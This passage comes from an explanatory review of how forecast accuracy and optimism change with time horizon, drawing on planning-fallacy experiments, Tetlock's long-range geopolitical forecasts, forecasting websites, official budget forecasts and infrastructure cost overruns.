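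Kanten's own experiments produced the opposite result. Participants who imagined doing a task a year ahead estimated up to 60% more working time than those who imagined doing it soon. Kanten's explanation is that an hour seems shorter to someone thinking about a whole year, so the job seems to need more hours. When Kanten and a colleague asked second-year psychology students to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the students expected distance in time to make the estimates shorter. Because participants only imagined the task, the experiments do not show which estimates were more accurate.

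Working time also differs from completion time. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) note in *Backward planning* that when someone finishes also depends on interruptions, competing tasks and procrastination, and that predictions of completion time are more prone to optimism than predictions of working time. An engineer may be right that a test needs ten hours of work and still finish it three weeks late.

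In a small test with real completion dates, Buehler and colleagues randomly gave students a deadline of one week or two for the computer tutorial. Students given one week predicted on average that they would take 3.9 days and took 4.3. Those given two weeks predicted 7.9 days and took 9.1. The average underestimate tripled from 0.4 to 1.2 days, but rose only from 9% to 13% of the time taken. The average error in either direction rose from 1.1 to 2.7 days, or from 26% to 30% of the time taken. Error therefore grew roughly in proportion to the length of the wait, and there is little sign that students became proportionally more optimistic. However, a difference of a few days is weak evidence about the effect of a difference of ten years.

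Researchers have since tested more rigorously whether distance leads to abstract thinking, the first link in construal level theory's explanation. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood report an experiment with 485 students, for which they published the analysis plan in advance. Participants imagined their lives either one day or one year ahead and then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of 25 actions. They could describe locking a door, for example, as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. Those who imagined life a year ahead chose 13.9 abstract descriptions on average, against 12.6 for those who imagined life a day ahead. The difference is 0.276 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.455), compared with 0.493 in an earlier review of published and unpublished studies.

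The effect is therefore probably real but small. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person thinking a year ahead will think more abstractly than a random person thinking a day ahead about 58% of the time. Any effect on optimism through abstraction is likely to be smaller still. For example, if an increase of one standard deviation in abstraction raised optimism by 0.3 standard deviations, a year of distance would raise it by about 0.08 standard deviations. Ten years might have a larger effect, since the earlier review suggests that the effect grows with distance in time. But Sánchez and colleagues list an unpublished study of 897 people in which distance slightly reduced abstraction.

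Kanten adds that the theory can support opposite predictions about planning. Abstract thinking might make a distant job seem simpler than it is, or it might lead people to consider similar jobs in general and so take the outside view. The theory therefore cannot settle whether long-range forecasts should be more optimistic, but it does help to explain why some remedies work less well at long horizons. Listing the steps of a task often makes people predict a later finish, but Moher (2012), in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, found that this works less well for distant tasks because people think of the steps themselves abstractly.

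### Distance from the news

People who have sat an exam cannot change their results but may wait months for them. Studies of such people come closer than planning studies to isolating feedback delay, because only the news is still to come. Sweeny and Krizan (2013) combined 71 samples in which people stated their expectations at two points, one further from personal feedback and one closer to it. Wilson and Sweeny (2024), in *Volatility in Expectations While Awaiting Important News*, report that expectations generally fell as the feedback approached, even in studies where people could no longer affect the outcome.

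Psychologists call this bracing, which means lowering one's expectations to prepare for bad news. Anxiety seems to play a part. Wilson and Sweeny describe an experiment in which students awaited the results of a verbal test. Students who attributed their anxiety to the test became less hopeful when the result was due, while those whom the experimenters led to blame caffeine stayed optimistic.

People sometimes lower their expectations because they have new information, rather than to brace for bad news. In *Grade prediction in the middle east*, students revised their predictions after taking an exam, and those who had done worst made the largest cuts. They had seen the questions by then, so they had good reason to change their minds.

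A fall in expectations also does not show that the earlier expectations were too high. Wilson and Sweeny followed 248 law graduates who waited four months for their California bar exam results. During the wait, the graduates gave themselves a 67% chance of passing on average. Of the 216 who later reported a result, 183 (85%) had passed. Even if the other 32 had all failed, the pass rate would have been 74%. The graduates were too pessimistic as a group, so bracing for bad news would have made their forecasts worse.

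Bracing may also interfere with learning. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* (2024) reports that the expectations of 625 students awaiting exam grades often changed and tended to become more pessimistic. Lower expectations softened the initial disappointment of a bad grade, but they made students learn less from the error. If a student expects 85 after the exam, lowers that to 75 during the wait and then gets 75, the grade matches the latest expectation, so the student may not notice that the original forecast was ten points too high. An organisation can avoid this by scoring its original forecast as well as later revisions.

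These results suggest that long delays could leave forecasters more optimistic than short ones, because people who won't learn the outcome for years have no need to brace for bad news. But the effect would apply mainly to forecasters with a personal stake, since Wilson and Sweeny note that people brace most when an outcome matters to how they see themselves and is beyond their control. An economist whose reputation rests on a forecast might brace as its date approaches, unlike a survey respondent who has forgotten making one.

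### Competing explanations and long horizons

If people underestimate how long tasks will take because they neglect obstacles, they will miss more obstacles over longer horizons. Suppose a plan allows for no setbacks, each planned month of work has a 5% chance of one, and each setback adds a month. A one-month job then has a 5% chance of finishing late, while a twelve-month project has a 46% chance, although the average overrun is 5% of the planned time for both. A manager who is equally sure of finishing both on time will therefore be much more overconfident about the longer project, even though the two plans underestimate the time needed by the same proportion on average.

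Prompting people to think about obstacles has had mixed results. According to Wiese and colleagues, *Planning for the near and distant future* (Peetz, Buehler and Wilson, 2010) found that people predict longer completion times when prompted to consider what might go wrong. In other experiments, similar prompts made no difference, perhaps because people who want to finish soon dismiss the problems they list. Wiese and colleagues had more success asking people to plan backwards from the finished task. In four experiments, this led to later predicted finishing times than planning forwards. In the one experiment that also recorded when people finished, it reduced the optimistic bias.

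Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed a different explanation, that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. If so, consulting one's memory will not remove the bias, though consulting a written record of actual durations might. Memory does not explain the tutorial students' optimism, however. They remembered finishing similar assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline, yet those in the control group predicted they would finish this one roughly five days before it. These figures concern only finishing dates, so memory may still distort estimates of working time.

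The memory account does not imply that optimism grows faster than the horizon. If people remember every task as 20% shorter than it was, they will expect a ten-day task to take eight days and a five-year project to take four years. The second error is much larger, but both are 20% of the actual duration.

Some apparent evidence of optimism about long tasks may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a software team's tasks take ten days on average, its estimates are right on average, and the estimates and actual times contain random errors of the same size. Suppose also that 80% of the variance in each comes from real differences between tasks. Under the usual linear assumptions, the average estimate for tasks that took A days is

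10 + 0.8 × (A − 10)

Tasks that took 20 days had an average estimate of 18, and tasks that took five days had an average estimate of six. Long tasks therefore look underestimated and short ones overestimated, although the team has no bias. The cause is regression to the mean. Tasks that took unusually long often did so partly through bad luck, which nobody could have included in the estimate. The pattern reverses if an analyst sorts the tasks by estimate instead of by actual duration. Tasks estimated at 20 days take 18 on average, and tasks estimated at five take six.

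*What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (The Shape of Code, 2024) reports that in almost all datasets of short internal software tasks, developers tend to underestimate the shorter tasks and overestimate the longer ones. This contradicts the common belief that developers underestimate long tasks, but sorting tasks by estimate would produce the same pattern even if the estimates were unbiased.

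The same problem affects forecasts of when a technology will arrive. If a researcher measures horizon by the date each forecaster predicted, random error will make the most distant forecasts look too pessimistic. If the researcher groups technologies by how long they took to arrive, forecasters will seem especially optimistic about the slow ones. The researcher can avoid both biases by fixing the horizon before anyone answers, for instance by asking everyone for the probability that a technology will arrive by 2035. The random deadlines in the tutorial experiment had the same advantage.

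### From personal tasks to technology

Like the thesis students, an engineer who predicts when a new battery will be ready for sale has a plan, controls some of the work and can explain away earlier delays. The planning fallacy is a plausible source of optimism here, but Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of large projects may also deliberately give low estimates to win approval.

The energy agency's analyst, who forecasts the price of other companies' batteries, is closer to the observers who predicted other students' completion times. Those observers were too pessimistic even when they saw only the student's plans, predicting 8.0 days, compared with 8.8 days when they saw only the student's record. The planning fallacy is therefore a poor explanation for optimism among outsiders. Most of the World Economic Forum's respondents, who expected driverless cars to spread far too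 soon, were presumably not building any. They may have trusted the companies' plans too much or misjudged how fast people replace their cars.

One experiment by Nussbaum and colleagues is more relevant to outsiders because the participants predicted events that they would not carry out themselves. They used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and they were more confident when they thought the experiments would take place further in the future. If the same applies to technology, an analyst who believes that battery costs fall at a steady rate would be more confident that the trend will hold in ten years than in one, although more could have disrupted it by then. An analyst who believes that batteries are close to their physical limits would be too confident that they will stagnate. Distance in time would make both analysts overconfident, but only the first would lean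 towards optimism.

An optimistic date is unlikely to make people finish developing a technology sooner, though builders might defend it on those grounds. In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) influenced people's predictions of when they would finish tasks and recorded when they did. The predictions affected completion times for tasks that people did in a single session, but not for tasks that took several. Developing a technology is more like the second kind of task, since it takes many sessions and usually many people.

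## Probability forecasts checked after 1 to 25 years

The planning experiments cover days or weeks. To learn how calibration changes over years, researchers need old probability forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The longest such record concerns nuclear weapons and national borders. Forecasting tournaments and websites have produced larger records over shorter periods. In most of these records, accuracy falls as the forecast horizon grows, but there is much less evidence that calibration gets worse.

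### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other highly educated people to forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last forecasts came due in 2022. Each forecaster judged the same countries at all three horizons, so the long-range forecasts could not score better just because forecasters had chosen easier countries for them.

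| Subject | Horizon | Share of events that happened | Forecasters' Brier score | Brier score from stating the base rate | Average forecast minus share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | +2 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 | +6 points |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | −3 points |
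| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 | −1 point |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 | −3 points |

In the researchers' regressions, the Brier score rose by about 0.002 per year of forecast horizon for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. Much of this rise reflects higher base rates at longer horizons rather than a loss of skill. Between the 5-year and 25-year horizons, the forecasters' score rose by 0.09 on borders and 0.04 on nuclear weapons, while the score from stating the base rate rose by 0.08 on both.

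On borders, the forecasters' score was about a third better than the base-rate score at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth better at 25. On nuclear weapons, they scored worse than the base rate at 5 years and much better at 10 and 25. The five-year nuclear result depends on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998, and the published scores have only two decimals, so small differences mean little. The base rate is also a demanding standard because it is known only in hindsight.

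The average probabilities also suggest that discrimination on nuclear weapons did not weaken over longer horizons. Experts gave an average probability of 58% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within five years and 3% to those that did not. At 25 years the figures were 72% and 9%, so the gap widened from 55 to 63 percentage points. On borders, the non-experts' gap was 33 points at 5 years, 39 at 10 and 27 at 25.

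Experts forecast better than non-experts only on nuclear weapons, where their Brier score over all horizons was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Nearly all of the difference was in discrimination, which was 0.046 for experts and 0.023 for non-experts. Miscalibration was 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts. On borders, experts had a Brier score of 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, and both had a miscalibration of 0.002.

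### Calibration and bias at each horizon

A miscalibration of 0.002 or 0.003 corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. That is impressive for forecasts of up to 25 years, but the researchers calculated it for all three horizons together, so errors at different horizons could cancel. For example, calibration could look perfect if events given a 30% chance happened 10% of the time at five years and 50% of the time at 25.

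The figure also depends mostly on very low probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 11 values between 0 and 100%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Non-experts gave a probability above 50% in only 83 of about 1,800 nuclear forecasts, and in 37 of those the event did not happen. Even if all 83 were 20 points too high, they would add less than 0.002 to the miscalibration score. Good calibration on unlikely events is therefore weak evidence that people can be trusted when they call a distant event likely.

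Bias is easier to compare across horizons because the researchers reported it for each one. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons most at 25 years, when their average forecast was about 18% and 12% of the events happened. They underestimated border change at every horizon. The 95% confidence intervals for bias exclude zero at 5 and 25 years for both subjects, although the article's text describes the 25-year border result as not significant.

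Predicting that a country will get nuclear weapons sooner than it does is the closest equivalent here to optimism about a technology, and this error was largest at the longest horizon. On borders, the same kind of forecaster expected too little change, and the bias was no larger at 25 years than at 5. A general tendency to expect too much change in the distant future would not explain both results.

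The answer scale may explain part of the nuclear pattern. The researchers told forecasters to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. A forecaster who believed the risk was 1% each year would put the five-year risk at 4.9% and answer zero, but would put the 25-year risk at 22% and answer 20%. Rounding would lower the first answer by about five points and the second by about two, so bias would seem to rise with the forecast horizon.

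By contrast, most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it for the longer horizons by less than a constant annual risk would imply. At a constant annual risk, a 20% probability over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these forecasters stayed too close to their first number. An engineer who did this with a new technology would start with a reasonable five-year forecast but be too pessimistic about the next 25 years.

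All these results come from a small study. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 took part in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. The small number of events is a more serious limit than the number of forecasters, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear during the period. If the researchers had counted the disputed border between China and India as changed, the 25-year score on borders would have been 0.17 instead of 0.15.

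A single rare event could also have reversed a ranking. In 1997, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but one attack would have put them behind. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, such as borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and many technologies change faster.

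### Political forecasts over one to five years

Most of Tetlock's questions had shorter horizons and were about topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared forecasts one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Open Philanthropy gives the scores, where lower miscalibration and higher discrimination are better.

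| Forecasters | Horizon | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Short | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts | Long | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | Short | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts | Long | 0.020 | 0.021 |

These miscalibration scores correspond to typical gaps of 14 to 16 percentage points. At the longer horizon, calibration was slightly worse for experts and slightly better for non-experts. Discrimination fell by about a fifth for experts and a tenth for non-experts. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but Open Philanthropy points out that the measured decline is smaller than that phrase suggests.

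*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites more worrying figures from the same book. Experts making long-term forecasts in their own field were overconfident by more than 20%, compared with about 3% for people making short-term forecasts outside their field. The groups differed in both horizon and expertise, so the comparison does not show how much of the overconfidence came from the longer horizon.

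The figures may still be consistent with the modest miscalibration scores. Most questions had three answers, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. If a forecaster overstates the probability of the favourite answer by 20 percentage points, the other two must be understated by a total of 20 points. If that shortfall is split evenly, the average squared gap is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/3, or 0.02, about the same as the scores in the table. A calibration score can therefore look reasonable while people are far too sure of the outcome they consider most likely.

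### The Good Judgment Project

Moore and colleagues' own data come from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The data cover 2,860 people and 344 questions about world events, which stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time, and they saw updated scores as questions closed. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

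The researchers used repeated forecasts on the same question to track confidence and accuracy as the closing date approached. Both rose, and confidence stayed slightly above accuracy throughout. Early forecasts were less accurate, but forecasters were, on average, correspondingly less confident in them. The exception was forecasts made with more than 95% confidence, which were generally no more accurate than those made with 86% to 95% and did especially badly when made early.

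Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped keep overconfidence low. But the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The tournament does not show whether they would have done worse with slower feedback, because everyone received prompt feedback.

A few of the Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for more than a year. Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished report from the project that measured forecasters' discrimination at different times before questions closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters, the project's name for its most accurate participants, did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were 125 days ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good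 Judgment Project*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

Extending these results to ten years would be risky. Only questions that stayed open for over a year count toward the 375-day figures, and they may have been easier or harder than the rest. The agency also chose the questions, rejecting those whose answers seemed more than 90% certain. A commenter in the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* argues that the decline in accuracy mainly reflects the choice of questions. Forecasters would show no skill at any horizon on questions about coin tosses, for example.

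### Why distant questions can look easier

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where mostly amateur forecasters give probabilities for future events. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 readings of the combined forecast on Metaculus, with horizons from one day to ten years. Whether accuracy fell at longer horizons depended on what was compared.

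| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Slightly better at long horizons (correlation with Brier score −0.02) | Slightly worse at long horizons (correlation 0.02) |
| Questions that took longer to settle against quicker ones | Slightly better (correlation −0.05) | No clear difference (correlation −0.01) |
| Earlier and later forecasts on the same question | Earlier forecasts generally worse | Earlier forecasts generally worse |

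These results can all be true because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. Suppose forecasters give the eventual winner of a close election a 50% chance a month ahead and a 60% chance a day ahead, for Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.16. They also give a crewed landing on Mars within five years a 10% chance at the start and a 2% chance with one year left. If no landing takes place, those forecasts score 0.01 and 0.0004. The later forecast is better on each question, but an analyst who pooled all four would find that the forecasts made a year or more ahead were far more accurate than those made a month or less ahead.

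Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes this problem, although different people may have made them. The comparison still cannot show how accuracy would fall over much longer periods. niplav's estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to over 10²⁰ years, depending on the comparison and the curve. Long-range data are also scarce. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with scorable forecasts from five years before they were settled.

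On both sites, events have happened less often than forecasters expected, and the shortfall has been greater at longer horizons. This pattern is consistent with optimism that grows with horizon, but the way analysts measure horizon may exaggerate it. They count the time from a forecast until someone settles the question. If a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, a "yes" can usually be settled as soon as the event happens, but a "no" can't be settled until the deadline.

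Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and the 50 that happen are spread evenly over the decade. In the first nine years, 45 questions are settled, all because the event happened. The other 55 are settled in the tenth year, and only five of those events happen. If analysts group the forecasts by how long the questions took to settle, the 50% forecasts look far too high for the last group, where about 9% of the events happened, and far too low for the rest, even though every forecast was well calibrated. Analysts can avoid this error by grouping forecasts by the deadline in the question, as Tetlock and colleagues did.

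## Optimism by horizon in public budgets and large projects

Official budget forecasts avoid the deadline problem that affects PredictionBook and Metaculus, because each one is for a stated year. An agency also forecasts the same quantity one, two and three years ahead, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of horizon. In most countries these forecasts are too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons. Large construction projects tend to cost more than their sponsors forecast, and those that take longest overrun the most. However, politicians and sponsors often benefit from optimistic numbers, so these records may reflect their incentives as well as their judgement.

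### Official forecasts one to three years ahead

Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points at the same horizons. Both biases more than tripled as the horizon tripled. Fewer countries publish forecasts three years ahead, so the averages do not cover exactly the same countries.

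Much of the budget error probably comes from the growth error, because slower growth reduces tax receipts. At the three-year horizon, each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast went with a budget balance about 0.5% of GDP worse than forecast. Growth forecasts that were 1.8 points too high would therefore account for an error of about 0.9% of GDP in the balance, out of a total of 1.5%.

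In forecasts made three years ahead, the United States and the United Kingdom overestimated their budget balances by around 3% of GDP, about the size of their average deficit. In effect, they kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Chile showed no optimism, which Frankel attributes to institutions that protect its forecasters from political pressure.

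*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) describes an extreme case. In 2000 the Greek government forecast that its deficit would fall below 2% of GDP in one year and below 1% in two, and become a surplus in three. The actual deficits were 4–5%. The government made similar forecasts every year for the next decade, and they were always too optimistic, especially at longer horizons. It had plenty of feedback, because after the first three years it could check a one-year, a two-year and a three-year forecast every year.

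To see how much of the bias was political, Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with the average of private economists' forecasts made within two months of the official ones.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Average overestimate one year ahead | Average overestimate two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (percentage points) | Governments | 0.47 | 1.24 |
| Economic growth (percentage points) | Private economists | 0.30 | 1.11 |
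| Budget balance (% of GDP) | Governments | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Budget balance (% of GDP) | Private economists | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Governments were more optimistic than private economists about both growth and budget balances. For growth, the bias rose by about 0.8 points between the two horizons in both groups. Private economists have much less reason to please a finance minister, so political pressure is a poor explanation for this rise. It may explain part of the rise in bias for budget balances, which was 0.7% of GDP for governments and 0.5% for private economists.

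Recessions are another possible explanation. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 3% in the tenth. An agency that always forecasts the most likely figure, 3%, will be 0.6 points too high on average. If it can predict half of all recessions one year ahead but none two years ahead, its average error will be 0.3 points at one year and 0.6 at two. The bias doubles with horizon, although the agency never forecasts more than the most likely outcome. Frankel and Schreger's data include the global recession that began in 2008, which hit many countries at once. After they allowed for such shared shocks, none of the eight averages in the table differed significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The differences between official and private forecasts remained significant, because a recession affects the errors of both groups and so largely cancels out when they are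 compared.

The clearest sign of political influence comes from the European Union, whose rules cap budget deficits at 3% of GDP. From 1999 to 2007, euro-area governments were very reluctant to forecast a deficit above the cap, even when they were already exceeding it. Private economists showed no such reluctance. Incentives can also produce pessimism. Frankel cites research suggesting that Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004 to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

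Stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings also tend to start too high and fall as the reporting date approaches, often ending slightly below actual earnings. A common explanation is that companies like optimistic forecasts early on but want a figure they can beat when they announce their results. If so, these forecasts are more optimistic at longer horizons because incentives change as the date approaches.

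### Cost overruns by type of project

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, and his colleagues. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) covers 258 projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. It measures overrun as the percentage by which the final construction cost exceeded the budget at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. *Different Cost Performance* (Cantarelli, van Wee and colleagues, 2012) applies the same method to 78 projects in the Netherlands.

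| Type of project | Projects in 20 countries | Average overrun | Dutch projects | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 26 | 10.6% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 15 | 21.7% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 37 | 18.6% |
| All | 258 | 28% | 78 | 16.5% |

About 86% of the projects in the international sample went over budget, compared with 55% of the Dutch ones. Overruns vary widely among projects of the same type. For bridges and tunnels in the international sample, the standard deviation is 62 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun.

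Forecasts of benefits can be even worse. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) reports that 25 rail projects attracted an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Traffic on 183 roads was 9.5% higher than forecast, so the road forecasts were slightly pessimistic.

Other types of project have larger overruns. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), nuclear power plants cost on average 120% more than estimated, and Olympic Games 159% more. Olympic overruns may be so large partly because the organisers cannot postpone the opening or drop events to save money.

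Researchers often cite Flyvbjerg's "iron law" that 99.5% of megaprojects miss at least one of their targets for cost, time and benefits (e.g. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects*, 2025). The figure is less informative than it looks because a project has to meet all three targets to count as a success. If projects had a 17% chance of meeting each target and the three were independent, only about 0.5% would meet them all. A project that opens a week late also counts as a miss, just like one that costs twice its budget.

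### Do longer projects overrun more?

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl knew how long 111 of their projects had taken from the decision to build until opening. They left out the ten that took 13 years or more, which did not fit a straight line, and found that

overrun (%) = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

The line gives an overrun of 23.6% for a five-year project and 46.8% for a ten-year project. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.10 to 7.17 percentage points per year. Duration accounts for only 12% of the variation in overruns, so the line predicts the overrun of any single project poorly.

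Part of this slope reflects differences between regions. North American bridges, tunnels and roads took less time than those elsewhere, and North American projects also tended to have smaller overruns. Giving each region its own intercept lowered the slope to 3.28 points per year, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 5.97.

| Projects | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All regions together | 23.6% | 46.8% |
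| Europe | 30.6% | 47.0% |
| North America | 15.1% | 31.5% |
| Other regions (rail only) | 72.6% | 89.0% |
| Dutch sample | 7.6% | 26.3% |

The Dutch figures come from Cantarelli and colleagues' own line, which has a slope of 3.74 points per year.

The researchers measured how long projects took, whereas a planner's horizon is how long they expected the project to take. The lines would otherwise imply that optimism grows with the horizon even relative to the size of the project, because these overruns are percentages of the original estimate. Suppose a hundred tunnels are each planned to take five years. Half finish on time and on budget, while the others hit unstable rock, take eight years and cost 15% more. An analyst would find that overruns rise by five percentage points per year of construction, although every planner had the same horizon.

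Cantarelli and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing late projects with punctual ones. The late ones overran by 18.5% on average and the punctual ones by 10.0%, but with so few projects, chance could easily produce this difference. Total duration predicted overruns better than delay did, which suggests that trouble during the work is not the whole explanation, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

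Size seems to explain even less of why longer projects overrun more. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl found no significant relationship between size and duration. Larger bridges and tunnels did have larger percentage overruns, by about 23 points for each tenfold increase in forecast cost, but larger roads and railways did not. In the Netherlands, smaller projects had somewhat larger percentage overruns on average. Complexity remains a possible explanation because nobody measured it.

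The Dutch data also show that costs rose, on average, before construction began. Each extra year between the decision to build and the start of construction was associated with five more percentage points of overrun, while each extra year of construction made almost no difference. Cost estimates for roads rose by an average of 17.6% before construction, and final costs were 2.9% below the new estimates. For railways, estimates rose by 21.5%, and final costs were 6.9% below the new estimates. Planners therefore appear too optimistic when final costs are compared with estimates from the decision to build, but slightly pessimistic when they are compared with estimates from the start of construction.

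This is better evidence of an effect of horizon than the comparison between long and short projects, because it follows the same projects over time. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found something similar for 44 chemical plants that used new processes. Initial estimates were less than half the final cost, and later ones were closer but still too low on average. But an early estimate may be too low because the plan changed. If residents win a tunnel instead of the planned surface road, the first estimate may have been accurate for the surface road.

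### Who gains from a low estimate

Some planners know that their estimates are too low. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe who may gain from it. A local government competing for a national grant looks better if its project seems cheap. Its consultants want the project to go ahead and hope to work on the next one. Builders may bid low because they expect to charge more when plans change after work begins. One British planner told interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but explained that high costs make national funding less likely.

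Errors in a project's estimates are usually discovered after approval, when cancelling the project is harder. Large infrastructure projects commonly take 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, while a typical electoral term is four years, so many of those responsible have left by the time anyone can compare the final cost with the estimate. Those who remain can blame someone else. An American planner described repeatedly lowering cost estimates and raising passenger forecasts at the request of a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake.

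The Sydney Opera House is the most famous example. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted construction to begin before an election so that no successor could stop the project. The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars. Cahill died in 1959, the year construction began, and the building opened in 1973 at a cost of 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. According to the architect's son, the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, and the overrun against the real budget was about 100%. On his account, most of the 1,400% overrun came from publishing a figure below the real budget rather than from a forecasting error.

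When planners already know the real costs, delayed feedback harms their forecasts by making it safer to give a false estimate, not by depriving them of information. Faster feedback would help only if someone held the planners responsible for the result.

It is hard to tell how common deliberate underestimation is. Interviews show that it happens, but the people interviewed may not be typical. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo cite a study of traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects, in which "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the roads. They attribute the difference to funding, since rail projects often compete for individual grants, while road agencies tend to receive a lump sum to divide among their projects. But agencies also build roads more often, so they have more chances to learn.

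Duration could also explain some of the difference in cost overruns, since railways took 6.3 years on average and roads 4.3. At 4.64 percentage points per year, the extra two years would account for about 9 of the 24 points between their average overruns. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl concluded that the type of project does not matter once its duration is known. But their test covered only 101 projects, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

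### Honest optimism and selection

Planners may also be sincerely wrong. The planning fallacy affects even people who expect to gain nothing from a low estimate, and Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo think it works alongside deception. Electoral politics alone cannot explain the estimates for the chemical plants, because the plants belonged to companies such as 3M and Texaco, which were spending their own money. But managers within a company may still compete for funds. The same companies forecast costs more accurately for ordinary plants than for plants with new processes. Since the incentives were similar, this fits the idea that practice with similar cases improves forecasts, though new processes are also harder to predict.

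Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that overruns can occur even when estimates are honest and right on average, simply because governments use the estimates to decide what to build. Suppose a ministry considers many tunnels, each of which would really cost 100 million. Each estimate is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 million, so the estimates are unbiased. The ministry builds the tunnels with estimates of 100 million or less. Their average estimate is 90 million, so together they cost 11% more than planned. No tunnel comes in under budget, because the ministry rejected every tunnel whose cost it had overestimated.

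Selection could also make overruns grow with horizon. If estimates for tunnels further off are less certain, they might be 60, 100 or 140 million. The ministry would again build those at 100 million or less, but their average estimate would now be 80 million and the overrun 25%. The overrun more than doubles, although the forecasters are unbiased at both horizons.

When governments favour projects with low cost estimates, even honest mistakes lead mostly to overruns. This weakens a common argument against honest error as the explanation for overruns. Flyvbjerg argues that if overruns came from mistakes or inadequate methods, costs would fall below the estimate about as often as they rise above it. That would be true if governments built every project they considered, or chose among them without looking at the estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau used a database of projects to show that the effect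 of this selection may be substantial, but they do not claim that it accounts for every overrun.

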